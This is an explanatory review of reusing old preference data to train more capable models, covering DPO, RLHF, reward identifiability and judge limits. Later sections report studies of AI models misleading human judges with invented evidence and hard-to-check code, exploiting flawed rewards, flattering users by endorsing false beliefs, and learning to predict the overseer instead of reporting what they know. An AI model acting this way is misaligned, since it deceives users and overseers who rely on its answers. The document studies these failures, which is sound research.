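Some habits that a model inherits from reused comparisons are not visible in the text. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, combined weak-pair data with judged pairs because their gains were complementary. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) then measured how often the 7B model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The rate rose from 12% before DPO to 32% after it. In half of the data, Qwen3 32B had written all the preferred answers and Qwen3 0.6B all the rejected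 ones, and the larger model abandons correct answers under objection 22.5 times as often as the smaller. Training on that half alone produced a rate of 35%, and training on it with the labels reversed produced a rate of 0.6%.

Only 11 of roughly 260,000 examples contained a user correcting a fact, and none of them showed the model wrongly giving in. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples had little effect. Reading or filtering an old dataset may therefore not reveal what a model will learn from it. A developer who plans to reuse one should at least know which models wrote it.

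Reuse can fail for reasons other than the data. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes using Olmo 3's comparisons of reasoning to train a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only part of its network for each token. The first attempt made the model less accurate, although the same recipe had caused no such loss in an ordinary model. DPO helped once the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread work evenly across the parts of the network.

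### Fresh pairs against old ones

Comparisons are off-policy when a model other than the one being trained wrote the answers. Comparing them fairly with on-policy ones requires the same judge to label both. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) used an existing preference model as that judge in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*. They tuned three models with DPO, either on the answers already in UltraFeedback or on the model's own answers. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

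| Model | Before | UltraFeedback answers | Own answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr 7B, before preference training | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2, 2.7B | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Llama gained three times as much from its own answers as from other models' answers in UltraFeedback, while Zephyr gained more than twice as much from the UltraFeedback answers as from its own. But in a second round, after training on the UltraFeedback answers, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from its own answers and only 3.0 from more UltraFeedback answers. The researchers infer that a model first needs varied examples, which it can't yet write itself, and later needs high-quality comparisons close to its own level.

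*InCo-DPO* (2025) supports this with pairs written by a stronger model, a 72B Qwen. These pairs worked better than on-policy pairs for a base Mistral model, but worse for Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B, which had already been instruction-tuned. The kind of task may matter too. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) reports that on-policy pairs help mostly where answers are right or wrong, as in mathematics, and make little difference to open-ended writing. Llama's large gain on AlpacaEval, which consists mainly of open-ended requests, is hard to reconcile with that finding.

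On balance, old comparisons can provide most of the preference data needed by a new model that has had little tuning, but they add little to one that already answers well. A developer can also combine old comparisons with new ones. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes generating one batch of on-policy pairs before training and mixing it with the existing data, which takes fewer resources than judging answers throughout training.

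### Adding new comparisons to old ones

Bai and colleagues had already used a mixture of old and new comparisons in 2022. They trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its answers, added these comparisons to the old ones, trained new reward models and policies on the combined data, and repeated the cycle. They did this because their reward models were unreliable at high scores, where the original data contained few answers.

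To check that the benefit didn't come from more data, the researchers trained two 52B policies with identical settings. One used about 44,000 of the original comparisons. The other used the same number, split equally between the original set, best-of-n sampling and the updated policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The new comparisons were also harder to predict. A reward model trained on all the data picked the preferred response in 74% of the original pairs, 70% of the best-of-n pairs and 67% of the pairs from updated policies.

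In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested what to do with old comparisons once new ones arrive. They ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human judges. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 prompts. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds gave the best gold scores. Using only the latest round did worse, and sampling from all rounds while keeping the total number of comparisons constant did only slightly better than that.

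The old comparisons therefore seem to have helped mostly by adding more data. Pooling could look better here than it would at a larger scale, because 1,000 comparisons is very few and Aouad and colleagues' theory implies that each further increase in data helps less. A developer with 100,000 new comparisons might gain little from adding the old ones.

Improvements became smaller after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Restarting the policy from its original checkpoint each round was safest, because a policy that continued from an overoptimised checkpoint often failed to recover. Wolf and colleagues used the same small policy and the same gold model throughout, so their oldest comparisons were never as outdated as comparisons from a previous generation of models would be.

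### What retraining the reward model can fix

Fitting a new reward model to old comparisons removes the mistakes specific to the previous model. It also lets the developer base the reward model on a larger network or on the new policy's own checkpoint, and refit it when the policy drifts.

Retraining on the same comparisons doesn't correct wrong labels or remove stylistic cues, and a larger network can learn those cues at least as well as a small one. It also doesn't add comparisons between answers better than any in the data, and collecting more pairs of answers from the old model wouldn't help much to fill that gap.

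Old comparisons are most worth keeping for mistakes that the new model rarely makes but could make again. If it almost never writes dangerous instructions, new pairs will contain almost none, and a reward model trained only on those pairs may not learn to penalise them. For ordinary requests, a developer can test the old data by having people compare 400 pairs of the new model's answers and counting how often the retrained reward model agrees with them. At Banerjee and colleagues' price of $1.30 per comparison, this costs about $520 and measures accuracy to within about five percentage points. Having two people judge some of the same pairs helps show whether a low score could be due to answers that are too close for people to agree on.

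## How a change in ability can change what a preference means

A labeller who picks the more cautious of two answers from a small model may think it is the better answer. Or the labeller may not trust a small model without the extra caution, and would pick the bolder answer from a stronger one. An old dataset records only the choice, so it can't be used to tell which reason the labeller had.

On one view, a preference is about the answer, regardless of which model produced it. A clear and correct explanation of photosynthesis is equally useful from a model of any size. Ordinary reward models fit this view, since they receive only the prompt and the answer. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) makes a similar case for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. The survey treats that reward as a compact record of preferences that another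 agent can use. Copied behaviour is less robust, because even a slight change in the environment can make it useless.

On another view, people judge a response partly by what they expect the model to do well. A user may want a weak model to show all its working, because it is likely to make mistakes and the working makes them easier to find. The same user may want only the result from a strong model.

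### An agent that can ask first

Suppose an AI agent manages someone's travel bookings. A right action is worth 1 to the user and a wrong one −3. Asking first ensures the right action but costs 0.2 in time and attention, so it is worth 0.8. If the agent is right with probability p, acting at once is worth on average

p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−3) = 4p − 3.

Acting at once is worth more than asking, which is worth 0.8, only if the agent's probability of being right, p, is above 0.95. For an agent that is right 80% of the time, acting at once is worth 0.2, so asking is better by 0.6. For one that is right 99% of the time, acting at once is worth 0.96, so it is better than asking by 0.16. If the 99% agent learns from sensible judgements of the 80% agent's behaviour, it will keep asking questions that the user would rather not answer.

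The opposite mistake does more harm, even though large-to-small reuse is usually the safer direction. An 80% agent that learns from judgements of the 99% agent to act immediately loses 0.6 per task.

The user's payoffs are the same for both agents, so the first view is right about outcomes. The second is right about choices made before the outcome is known. Reuse depends on whether a set of comparisons records preferences about outcomes or about these choices.

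### Preferences based on regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge decisions as well as outcomes. The usual assumption is that people compare the total reward in two stretches of behaviour. They propose that people instead compare regret, which measures how far the decisions fell short of the best ones available:

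regret = sum over all steps of [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)].

Here V\*(s) is the total reward an agent can expect from situation s if it makes the best choice at every step, and Q\*(s, a) is the total if it takes action a first and makes the best choices afterwards. The difference Q\* − V\* is the action's advantage, which is zero for the best action and negative for any other. The probability of preferring one stretch over another is a logistic function of the difference in their regret, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

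One of their examples compares two short clips of a car. In one, the car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends. In the other, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward so far, but most people would surely prefer the second.

If preferences are modeled using regret, and acting at once is treated as an action that succeeds with probability p, then the booking preferences depend on the agent's ability. For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, asking has an advantage of 0 and acting has an advantage of −0.6. For one that succeeds 99% of the time, asking has an advantage of −0.16 and acting has an advantage of 0. The predicted share of judges who prefer asking therefore falls from 65% for the first agent to 46% for the second, even though nobody's payoffs have changed.

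The researchers tested the idea on people by teaching them a game in which a delivery van earns and loses money, then having them compare short routes. After filtering, the data contained 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for total reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model gave people's actual choices a typical probability of about 57%, and the total reward model about 54%. Regret led to near-optimal policies more often than total reward when there were few preferences, but both methods always did when there were many.

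The advantage is modest but real. The theory assumes that people recognise good decisions and value them above lucky results, and the researchers deliberately made the best route hard to find from most positions. But every participant judged the same van on the same map, so the experiment doesn't show whether preferences change when a system becomes more able.

The best defense of the first view comes from the same paper. Regret and total reward predict the same preference between two stretches of behavior if both start in the same situation, run to the end and involve no chance. Two complete answers to a self-contained question fit this description, as long as the judge can tell how good each one is. Ability should therefore matter mainly when an answer is part of something longer, such as a clarifying question or a step in an agent's plan.

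### When a developer mistakes advantage for reward

If people do judge by regret, a reward model trained in the usual way learns an approximation of the advantage rather than a reward, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*.

Using the advantage as a reward can be harmless within one environment. If the best action in every situation scores exactly zero, this reward leads to the same best policies as the true reward. No action scores above zero, so an agent can't make up for a low score now with a high one later.

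Learned scores are not exact, though, and comparisons between stretches of equal length can't reveal a constant added to every step. If the errors give a positive total to a loop of actions that ends where it began, an agent that maximizes its total score will repeat the loop forever instead of finishing the task. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will finish even when it should carry on. The researchers compared using the advantage as a reward with picking the highest-advantage action in 1,080 tests in small grid worlds. The two methods performed differently in 75 runs, and the loop totals predicted the better method in 73 of them.

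Language-model training mostly avoids this problem because it treats each reply as a complete task and doesn't add up scores over a conversation. Knox and colleagues point out that this is hard to justify if the scores are rewards, since the benefit of a good reply may come several turns later. If the scores are advantages, they already account for later turns, so choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct, although the code is the same in both cases.

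The difference matters when a developer reuses the scores. An advantage records which action was best for one agent in one environment. In the booking example, the scores learned from the 80% agent are 0 for asking and −0.6 for acting. A developer can't recover the payoffs of 1 and −3 from those two numbers, so can't use them to calculate what a 99% agent should do. Knox and colleagues mention better generalisation to changed environments as a reason to learn a true reward, but warn that the known way of learning one from regret-based preferences is difficult for tasks as complex as dialogue.

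The standard method of preference training for language models follows from either assumption, as *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes. Its success therefore can't show which interpretation is right.

### Rewards that the data cannot tell apart

Even unlimited data may fit several different rewards. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which changes to a reward leave each kind of data the same. The ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the policy the developer wants, but it can start to matter when the environment changes.

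In the booking example, suppose we can learn from the data only that acting at once is worth 0.2 on average for the 80% agent. Payoffs of 1 for a right action and −3 for a wrong one give this average, but so do payoffs of 0.25 and 0. For a 99% agent, acting at once is worth 0.96 under the first pair and about 0.25 under the second. Asking is still worth 0.8, so the agent should now act at once under the first pair but still ask under the second.

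Skalse and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity affects all data that depend on the reward only through Q-values, the expected totals defined above. This includes regret-based preferences, because regret depends only on Q-values. Wherever the new environment's dynamics (the chances of each outcome after an action) differ from the old ones, the learned reward could have any average value. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that data with this ambiguity can't guarantee the right policy after any change in dynamics. A similar problem affects many kinds of data when the new agent discounts future rewards at a different rate.

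Comparisons based on total reward do better because, if judges' errors follow the logistic formula exactly, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of everything that can happen in the environment. In the booking example, judges would prefer a prompt, correct action over asking in 55% of comparisons, and asking over a wrong action in 98%. Those rates correspond to reward gaps of 0.2 and 3.8, so acting is better than asking when the chance of being right is above 3.8 / (3.8 + 0.2), or 95%.

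This works only because the judges make errors. A judge who always picked the better outcome would reveal the order of the three outcomes but not the gaps between them. Knox and colleagues (2022) illustrate the same point with a gamble. A safe option pays 0, and a risky one is equally likely to win 11 or lose 10, so the risky option is better on average. If the prize were 9, the safe option would be better, but the three payoffs would still rank in the same order.

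Inferring the size of the gap from judges' errors is fragile. If judges preferred the prompt right action 60% of the time instead of 55%, the inferred gap would double to 0.4 and the threshold would fall to about 90%. Real labellers also disagree for many reasons unrelated to the size of the gap.

Regret-based preferences can identify the best policy for the current system even when the preferences contain no errors, but they lack the information a developer needs for the next one. Outcome-based preferences contain that information, but it is hard to extract reliably.

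For text, this ambiguity arises only when the reward depends on what happens after the action, not just on the situation and the action. For example, the value of an agent's decision to book a flight depends on whether it books the right one. A poem's value depends only on its text, so a more capable author doesn't change what a preference for that poem means.

### Conditions for transfer

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have looked for conditions under which a reward remains valid when the dynamics change. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a learned reward "disentangled" if it leads to the same best policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics considered.

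*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) describes several ways to get a transferable reward. A developer can allow only rewards that depend on the situation and not on the action, or can learn the reward from at least two experts who share a goal but face sufficiently different dynamics. A reward learned from a single expert is still guaranteed to transfer to small changes in dynamics.

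The booking example shows why a second expert helps. Suppose judges also evaluate an agent that is right 60% of the time, for which acting at once is worth −0.6. Writing a for the payoff of a right action and b for that of a wrong one, the developer has two equations:

0.8a + 0.2b = 0.2 and 0.6a + 0.4b = −0.6.

The only solution is a = 1 and b = −3, the true payoffs.

If the second agent is right 81% of the time, the equations still have one solution, but a small error in the estimates can lead to the wrong decision. The true value of acting is 0.24. If the developer estimates it as 0.23, the solution is a = 0.8 and b = −2.2. Acting at once would then seem to be worth only 0.77 for a 99% agent, so the developer would wrongly make it ask. The same error of 0.01 in the 60% agent's value would leave the decision correct. Two checkpoints of nearly equal ability are therefore a poor basis for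 predicting preferences about a much better model.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an extreme case. An agent moves between a good state and a bad one, and a reward is learned from the behaviour of one expert in each of two environments. In both, actions have almost no effect on which state the agent ends up in, so the exact opposite of the true reward explains the experts' behaviour almost perfectly. In a third environment, where one action keeps the agent in the good state and the other takes it out, the learned reward favours leaving. People's judgements of a system too weak to affect the outcome may likewise reveal little about which outcomes they want.

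*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for choosing which environments to learn a reward from. The algorithm first cycles through all the environments, then repeatedly picks the one expected to add the most information about the reward. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward. A developer could choose which models to collect comparisons on in the same way, but the proofs assume near-ideal experts and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, and nobody has a list of such features for good writing.

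*Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) comes closest to testing a change in ability. The researchers changed the agent's own dynamics in simulated control tasks, kept its goal the same, and retrained it on the learned reward without new demonstrations. The reward was still useful, which is encouraging, but learning to move a simulated body is very different from answering questions.

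A serious objection to treating a change in ability as a change in dynamics is that, strictly speaking, the dynamics stay the same. A language model's actions are words, and a larger model adds words to a text in exactly the same way as a small one, so only the policy is better. If judges score finished texts whose quality they can see, this objection is correct and the transfer theorems don't apply. Ability works like a change in dynamics only when judges evaluate a step whose result is still to come, such as the decision to act or ask.

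### What the judge could have chosen

A choice is also evidence about the options a person turned down, and a developer can be wrong about what those were. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches their eye. A robot that assumes the shopper also noticed the cheaper, larger packet will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging and paying more.

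They simulated such errors in small grid worlds where a person demonstrates a path to a goal past patches of lava. Most errors did little damage. Some cancel out on average if the person would make the same choice from either set of options and each error is as likely as its reverse. The damage was greatest when the robot's model of the person's options wrongly included the best path and also left out some of the paths that were available. The average loss was then 2.06, compared with 0.23 for the next-worst kind of error. In one case, the person had only bad paths to choose from and picked the one with slightly less lava. All the other paths that the robot considered were shorter and had less lava, so it inferred that the person preferred long paths through lava.

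A labeller may prefer a small model's answer only because the alternative was worse. Pairwise comparisons largely avoid this problem because the dataset records both options. If a small model writes two rambling proofs and the labeller picks the less rambling one, a reward model trained on the pair learns to score rambling lower. The problem returns if the developer keeps only the preferred answers and trains a larger model to imitate them, because this treats the better of two weak answers as the best possible answer.

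Ratings can cause a similar problem, because a judge who gives an answer 8 out of 10 may mean that it is good for a small model. If the judge is equally lenient toward both answers to a prompt, the difference between their scores is unaffected. But the leniency does distort a comparison between the old model's 8 and an 8 given to a new model under a stricter standard.

### When the model of the world changes

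So far, the outcomes have stayed the same. But a more capable system may also divide the world into different categories, so that the terms someone used to state a value no longer match anything in its model.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer basic or clearly defined objects, and it has to reinterpret its goal before it can plan. An ontology is the set of states and things that a model of the world contains, and de Blanc calls this situation an ontological crisis.

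De Blanc proposes translating each state of the new model into states of the old one and then applying the old values. The translation should let each model predict what the other predicts as accurately as possible. In the example, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four locations, then discovers that there are five. The best translation found matched the two ends with near certainty and split the new middle location about equally between the second and third old ones, so the agent still went to the right-hand end.

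That answer is intuitive, but it depends on the goal being easy to recognise in both models. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second location, the new middle one would have received about half the value, a compromise that the original goal didn't call for. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It handles only models with a finite number of states and is too slow for large ones.

Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* extends the problem from one agent to two, a person and an AI with a better model of the world. People care about things they infer rather than observe directly, such as whether a stranger is happy. These are latent variables in the person's model, and the AI's model may contain nothing that matches them, for example if the person values the happiness of ghosts.

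According to Wentworth, comparisons don't solve this because they reveal only a person's estimate of what that person values. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person will rank a world low if the pictures include a mass grave, but may miss a killing that never made the news. The AI could conclude that people mainly want killings to go unreported. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead would work only if they could predict the consequences.

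An old reward model can always score an improved policy's outputs, because its input is still text, but the scores may no longer track what the labeller cared about. De Blanc considers the equivalent idea, a goal defined purely by what the agent perceives, and rejects it because perceptions are only a proxy for the changes people want in the world. The same objection seems to apply to reward models.

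Suppose labellers wanted sound proofs, and every proof that an old model wrote was either sound or obviously broken. A preference for sound proofs and a preference for convincing ones would then explain the labellers' comparisons equally well. A small reward model may not represent the difference. A larger one trained on the same comparisons could represent it, but would have no evidence about which preference the labellers had. This matters once a stronger policy writes proofs that are convincing but wrong.

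Other replies try to show that values can still apply when a model of the world improves. A review posted with *The Pointers Problem* points out that people learn too, so their values can't be tied to one fixed and mistaken model. It proposes starting with a loose description of the world and requiring each later model to refine it, with a rule for mapping the new model's states back to that description. The old values then always apply, although someone still has to write the loose description.

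*Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which two different models must contain matching concepts. Roughly, the concept has to explain all of the connection between several parts of the world, and it must be possible to infer the concept from any one part. For example, either half of a long series of coin flips is enough to estimate the coin's bias, and once the bias is known, knowing one half doesn't help predict the other. Concepts like this can in principle be translated between models, though finding the match can still be hard. Many things labellers care about, such as whether a text is in French, may come close to meeting the conditions, but it is much less clear that tact or fairness does.

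### Two possible remedies

The simplest remedy is to show judges whether the booking was right and have the reward model score the completed result. Reinforcement learning then averages these scores. The 80% agent gets an average reward of 0.2 by acting and learns to ask, while the 99% agent gets 0.96 and learns to act. The same reward model works for both agents without any information about their ability.

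This fails if the judges see the outcome but the reward model's input leaves it out. Suppose the model scores only the decision to act or ask, and is trained on the choices of judges who compared the results. A judge who always picks the better result will favour acting whenever it turns out right, so acting wins most comparisons for any agent that is right more than half the time, although the true threshold is 95%. If the judges' errors follow the logistic formula, the threshold rises only to about 91%. Each comparison counts once, however bad the mistake was, so rare but serious mistakes get too little weight. The reward model's input has to include the outcome, and its scores have to reflect how much worse a wrong booking is.

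Outcome scoring is also slow, since some results appear only after weeks. It needs a judge who can tell a good outcome from a bad one, which becomes harder as systems improve.

The other remedy is to include the system's ability in the reward model's input. A developer could add the system's measured accuracy on similar tasks to each comparison, show the judges the same figure, and collect comparisons from systems of clearly different ability. The reward model could then learn that asking is better when accuracy is 80% and acting is better when it is 99%.

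It would work best for abilities between those in the data. If the comparisons came from systems that are right 60% and 80% of the time, most judges would prefer asking in both cases (about 80% and 65% of them, by the logistic formula). The reward model would have to infer from the shrinking majority that acting becomes better above 95%. The two equations above give that result, but a neural network may not learn them. The accuracy figure also has to fit the task. If an agent is right 99% of the time overall but only 90% of the time on complicated trips, the overall figure favors acting at once, even though doing so on those trips loses 0.2 compared with asking.

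None of these studies tests either remedy on a language model. A cheap first experiment would be to show judges the same pairs of answers with different statements about the author's reliability. If preferences about explanations and summaries stayed the same while preferences about asking questions, hedging and showing the working shifted, a developer could reuse the first group of comparisons and collect the second group again for each new model.

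## When the judge cannot follow the system being judged

A labeller can want the same thing from every model and still record the wrong choice. Someone who wants working programs will reject a small model's program that crashes at once, but may approve a larger model's program that fails only on unusual inputs. The labeller's preference is the same in both cases, unlike preferences about whether a system should act or ask first, which change with the system's ability.

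The damage to a reward model depends on how the judge errs. Suppose each pair contains a correct answer and a wrong one, and the judge notices the flaw 20% of the time. If the judge guesses at random the rest of the time, the correct answer wins 60% of comparisons and still scores 0.41 higher under the Bradley–Terry model. But if the wrong answer looks better whenever the judge misses the flaw, the correct answer wins only 20% of comparisons, and the wrong one scores 1.39 higher. More comparisons from the same judge would then increase the statistical confidence in the wrong ranking.

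### Training that makes errors harder to spot

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (They are a different team from the one behind the automated weak-to-strong project.) They trained 7B models on two tasks with known right answers. In the first, from the QuALITY dataset, the model answers a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. In the second, from the APPS dataset, it writes a Python program, which counts as correct only if it passes every test for that problem (34 on average).

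For the reading task, the team ran PPO with two reward models. One was trained on people's evaluations of arguments about such questions, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots. The team had too few human judgements of programs to train a third, so a program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the judges in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

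The judges were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes for each question and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
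| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose although the models' accuracy barely changed. The last column covers only the questions that a model got wrong both before and after training. With the task-specific reward model, the judges ended up wrong more than half the time. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so lower effort doesn't explain these errors.

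Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version's evidence was more convincing. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its wrong programs could pass all the tests a judge wrote. As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled judges far less often.

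#### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the set-up caused much of the effect. The reward models for the reading task were not given the passage, so they could not check an argument against it. The policy received only about the first 480 tokens. When the critics asked GPT-4o whether these extracts contained enough information to answer the question, it said no for 86–88% of them. Under these conditions, the policy could learn little except how to make its answers sound right.

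They reran the reading task with the general reward model, a newer Llama policy that reasoned before answering, and full passages for both models. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings. The original team told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real judges can't check everything either.

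The critique makes it doubtful that ordinary training misleads judges this much. The human measurements still show that a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate, even when its size doesn't change. But this policy usually lacked the correct answer too, whereas a system more capable than its judge can find answers the judge can't. The corrected run suggests that honest answers are the easier way to earn reward when the policy can find the correct answer and the reward model can check it. Neither experiment covers the harder case, where the policy can find the answer but the reward model can't check it.

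### Flawed rewards and more capable agents

A flaw in a reward may do no harm until an agent is skilled enough to exploit it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* using four simulations: road traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards and trained agents on them, varying the number of parameters in the agents' networks by two to four orders of magnitude.

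In one traffic task, the aim was short commutes but the reward was average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car onto a motorway, slowing the others a little. Larger ones kept the car stopped on the ramp. If merging slows 20 cars from 30 to 25 metres per second and the merging car drives at 20, the average speed is 24.8, compared with 28.6 if the car stays stopped on the ramp. Stopping the car earns a higher reward at every network size, but only the larger networks found that strategy.

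True reward fell as networks grew for five of the nine flawed rewards, abruptly in four of those cases. It did not fall for the remaining four flawed rewards. In Riverraid, for instance, the researchers rewarded agents for surviving without shooting, and larger networks also scored more points because they survived longer. In most of the harmful cases, the flawed and true rewards were positively correlated, so a positive correlation did not guarantee safety.

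Pan and colleagues also tried to detect harmful policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, usually a small one. On at least one task, every detector they reported did at most slightly better than chance.

These results seem to conflict with those of Gao and colleagues, whose larger policy did not overoptimise sooner, but differences between the experiments could explain this. A language model begins with sensible answers and mostly reweights them, and Gao and colleagues compared their policies at equal distances from the starting point. The simulated agents did not begin with sensible behaviour, so a larger network could adopt a completely different strategy. Smooth results at two policy sizes also can't rule out an abrupt change at a third. The early peak of the 8B policy under a 4B thinking judge looks more like the simulation results. A developer who reuses an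 old reward model to train a much larger policy should therefore test the trained policy against fresh, trusted judgements, because good results at smaller sizes may not hold at larger ones.

### Sycophancy in reward models

People tend to favour answers that agree with them, and a reward model can learn this preference from their comparisons. A model trained with that reward model may then endorse a user's mistaken view, which researchers call sycophancy.

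Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes sycophancy worse. Suppose a user states a false belief and the policy before RLHF agrees 20% of the time. If every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than every correction and the KL penalty β is 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of agreement by e^0.5, which raises the rate to 29%. At β = 0.25, the rate reaches 65%. If the policy initially agreed only 1% of the time, the rate would rise to 1.6% at β = 1, so a more capable model that rarely agrees with false beliefs before RLHF has some protection.

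Judges can prefer flattery in most pairs without producing this bias. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the direction of the bias depends on the average log-odds that judges choose an agreeing answer over a correction. Suppose judges choose agreement 55% of the time in most pairs, but only 1% of the time in the one pair in twenty where agreeing would be dangerous. The average is then slightly below zero, and gentle optimisation makes the policy less sycophantic.

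To see how common the bias is, Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts containing a user's mistake and had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-n sampling made agreement more common as n grew, and on the rest it made agreement less common.

#### Does a larger reward model flatter less?

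*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) has the cleanest comparison by size. The study tested two Skywork reward models built on Qwen3 and trained with the same pipeline, and measured how often a user's wrong suggestion made a reward model abandon a correct judgment.

| Reward model | School mathematics | General knowledge (MMLU) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | 59.6% | 34.6% |
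| 8B | 25.2% | 21.9% |

*SycoPhantasy* (2026) reports a similar trend among small vision-language models used as scorers, with a correlation of −0.96 between size and sycophancy.

Studies of the models that write answers, by contrast, more often find that larger models are more sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts early tests in which larger language models more often repeated a user's preferred answer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a comparison of twelve models in which the larger ones were more sycophantic because they were better at inferring what the user believed. In Blank and colleagues' study, the 32B Qwen3 model also abandoned correct answers far more often than the 0.6B one. But *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that such trends depend on the setting, and that differences in model family, preference data and test design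 may explain some of them.

Part of the confusion may come from counting changed answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of a suggestion from the model's initial confidence. Suppose a suggestion moves the log-odds by 2 towards a wrong answer. A model that favoured the right answer by 1 will switch, while one that favoured it by 3 won't, although the suggestion influenced both equally. The 8B reward model may therefore resist suggestions mainly because it is more confident in the right answers. On questions that are hard even for an 8B model, suggestions could change its answers as easily as the small model's.

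Yao and colleagues applied this measure to 13 checkpoints of 7B and 8B models. Every pretrained model already gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable person's. The tendency to give up an answer because the user objected appeared mostly after post-training. When the objection included another answer, most post-trained models gave up high-confidence answers about as often as low-confidence ones. New comparisons would address only part of the problem, because some deference comes from the underlying language model.

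Reuse is worrying when a small reward model that is easily swayed by a false claim is paired with a large policy that is good at guessing what the user wants to hear. The large policy's better knowledge counteracts this risk, but the studies above don't establish which effect is stronger.

### Learning to predict the judge

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu describe a more general worry in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault while the diamond's owner watches through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI can predict what happens in the vault, so it might know about the theft, but the owner would still see a diamond on the screen.

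Suppose the owner trains the AI to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" and can check the answers only in simple cases. The AI could learn to report what it knows, or it could learn to predict what a person watching the screen would say. Both strategies give the same answers in every case the owner can check, so the owner can't use the training data to tell them apart. They differ only when the camera shows something false.

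Mistaken labels make this worse. If 2% of the owner's labels are wrong in a predictable way, an honest AI matches 98% of the labels, but an AI that predicts the owner's answers can match them all, so training would favour the second AI. More data from the same owner wouldn't help, and a larger model may be better at learning the owner's mistakes.

Developers train a reward model to predict the judge's preferences, so a model that fits its comparisons perfectly has learned the judge's blind spots as well as the judge's standards. Training a larger reward model on the same comparisons wouldn't remove those blind spots.

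The argument doesn't prove that a real model will learn this strategy. A pretrained model may already represent whether a statement is true, and reporting that could be easier to learn than predicting a person's mistakes in detail. The lower sycophancy of the 8B Skywork model is mildly encouraging, though its developers curated the comparisons and may have removed much of the flattery.

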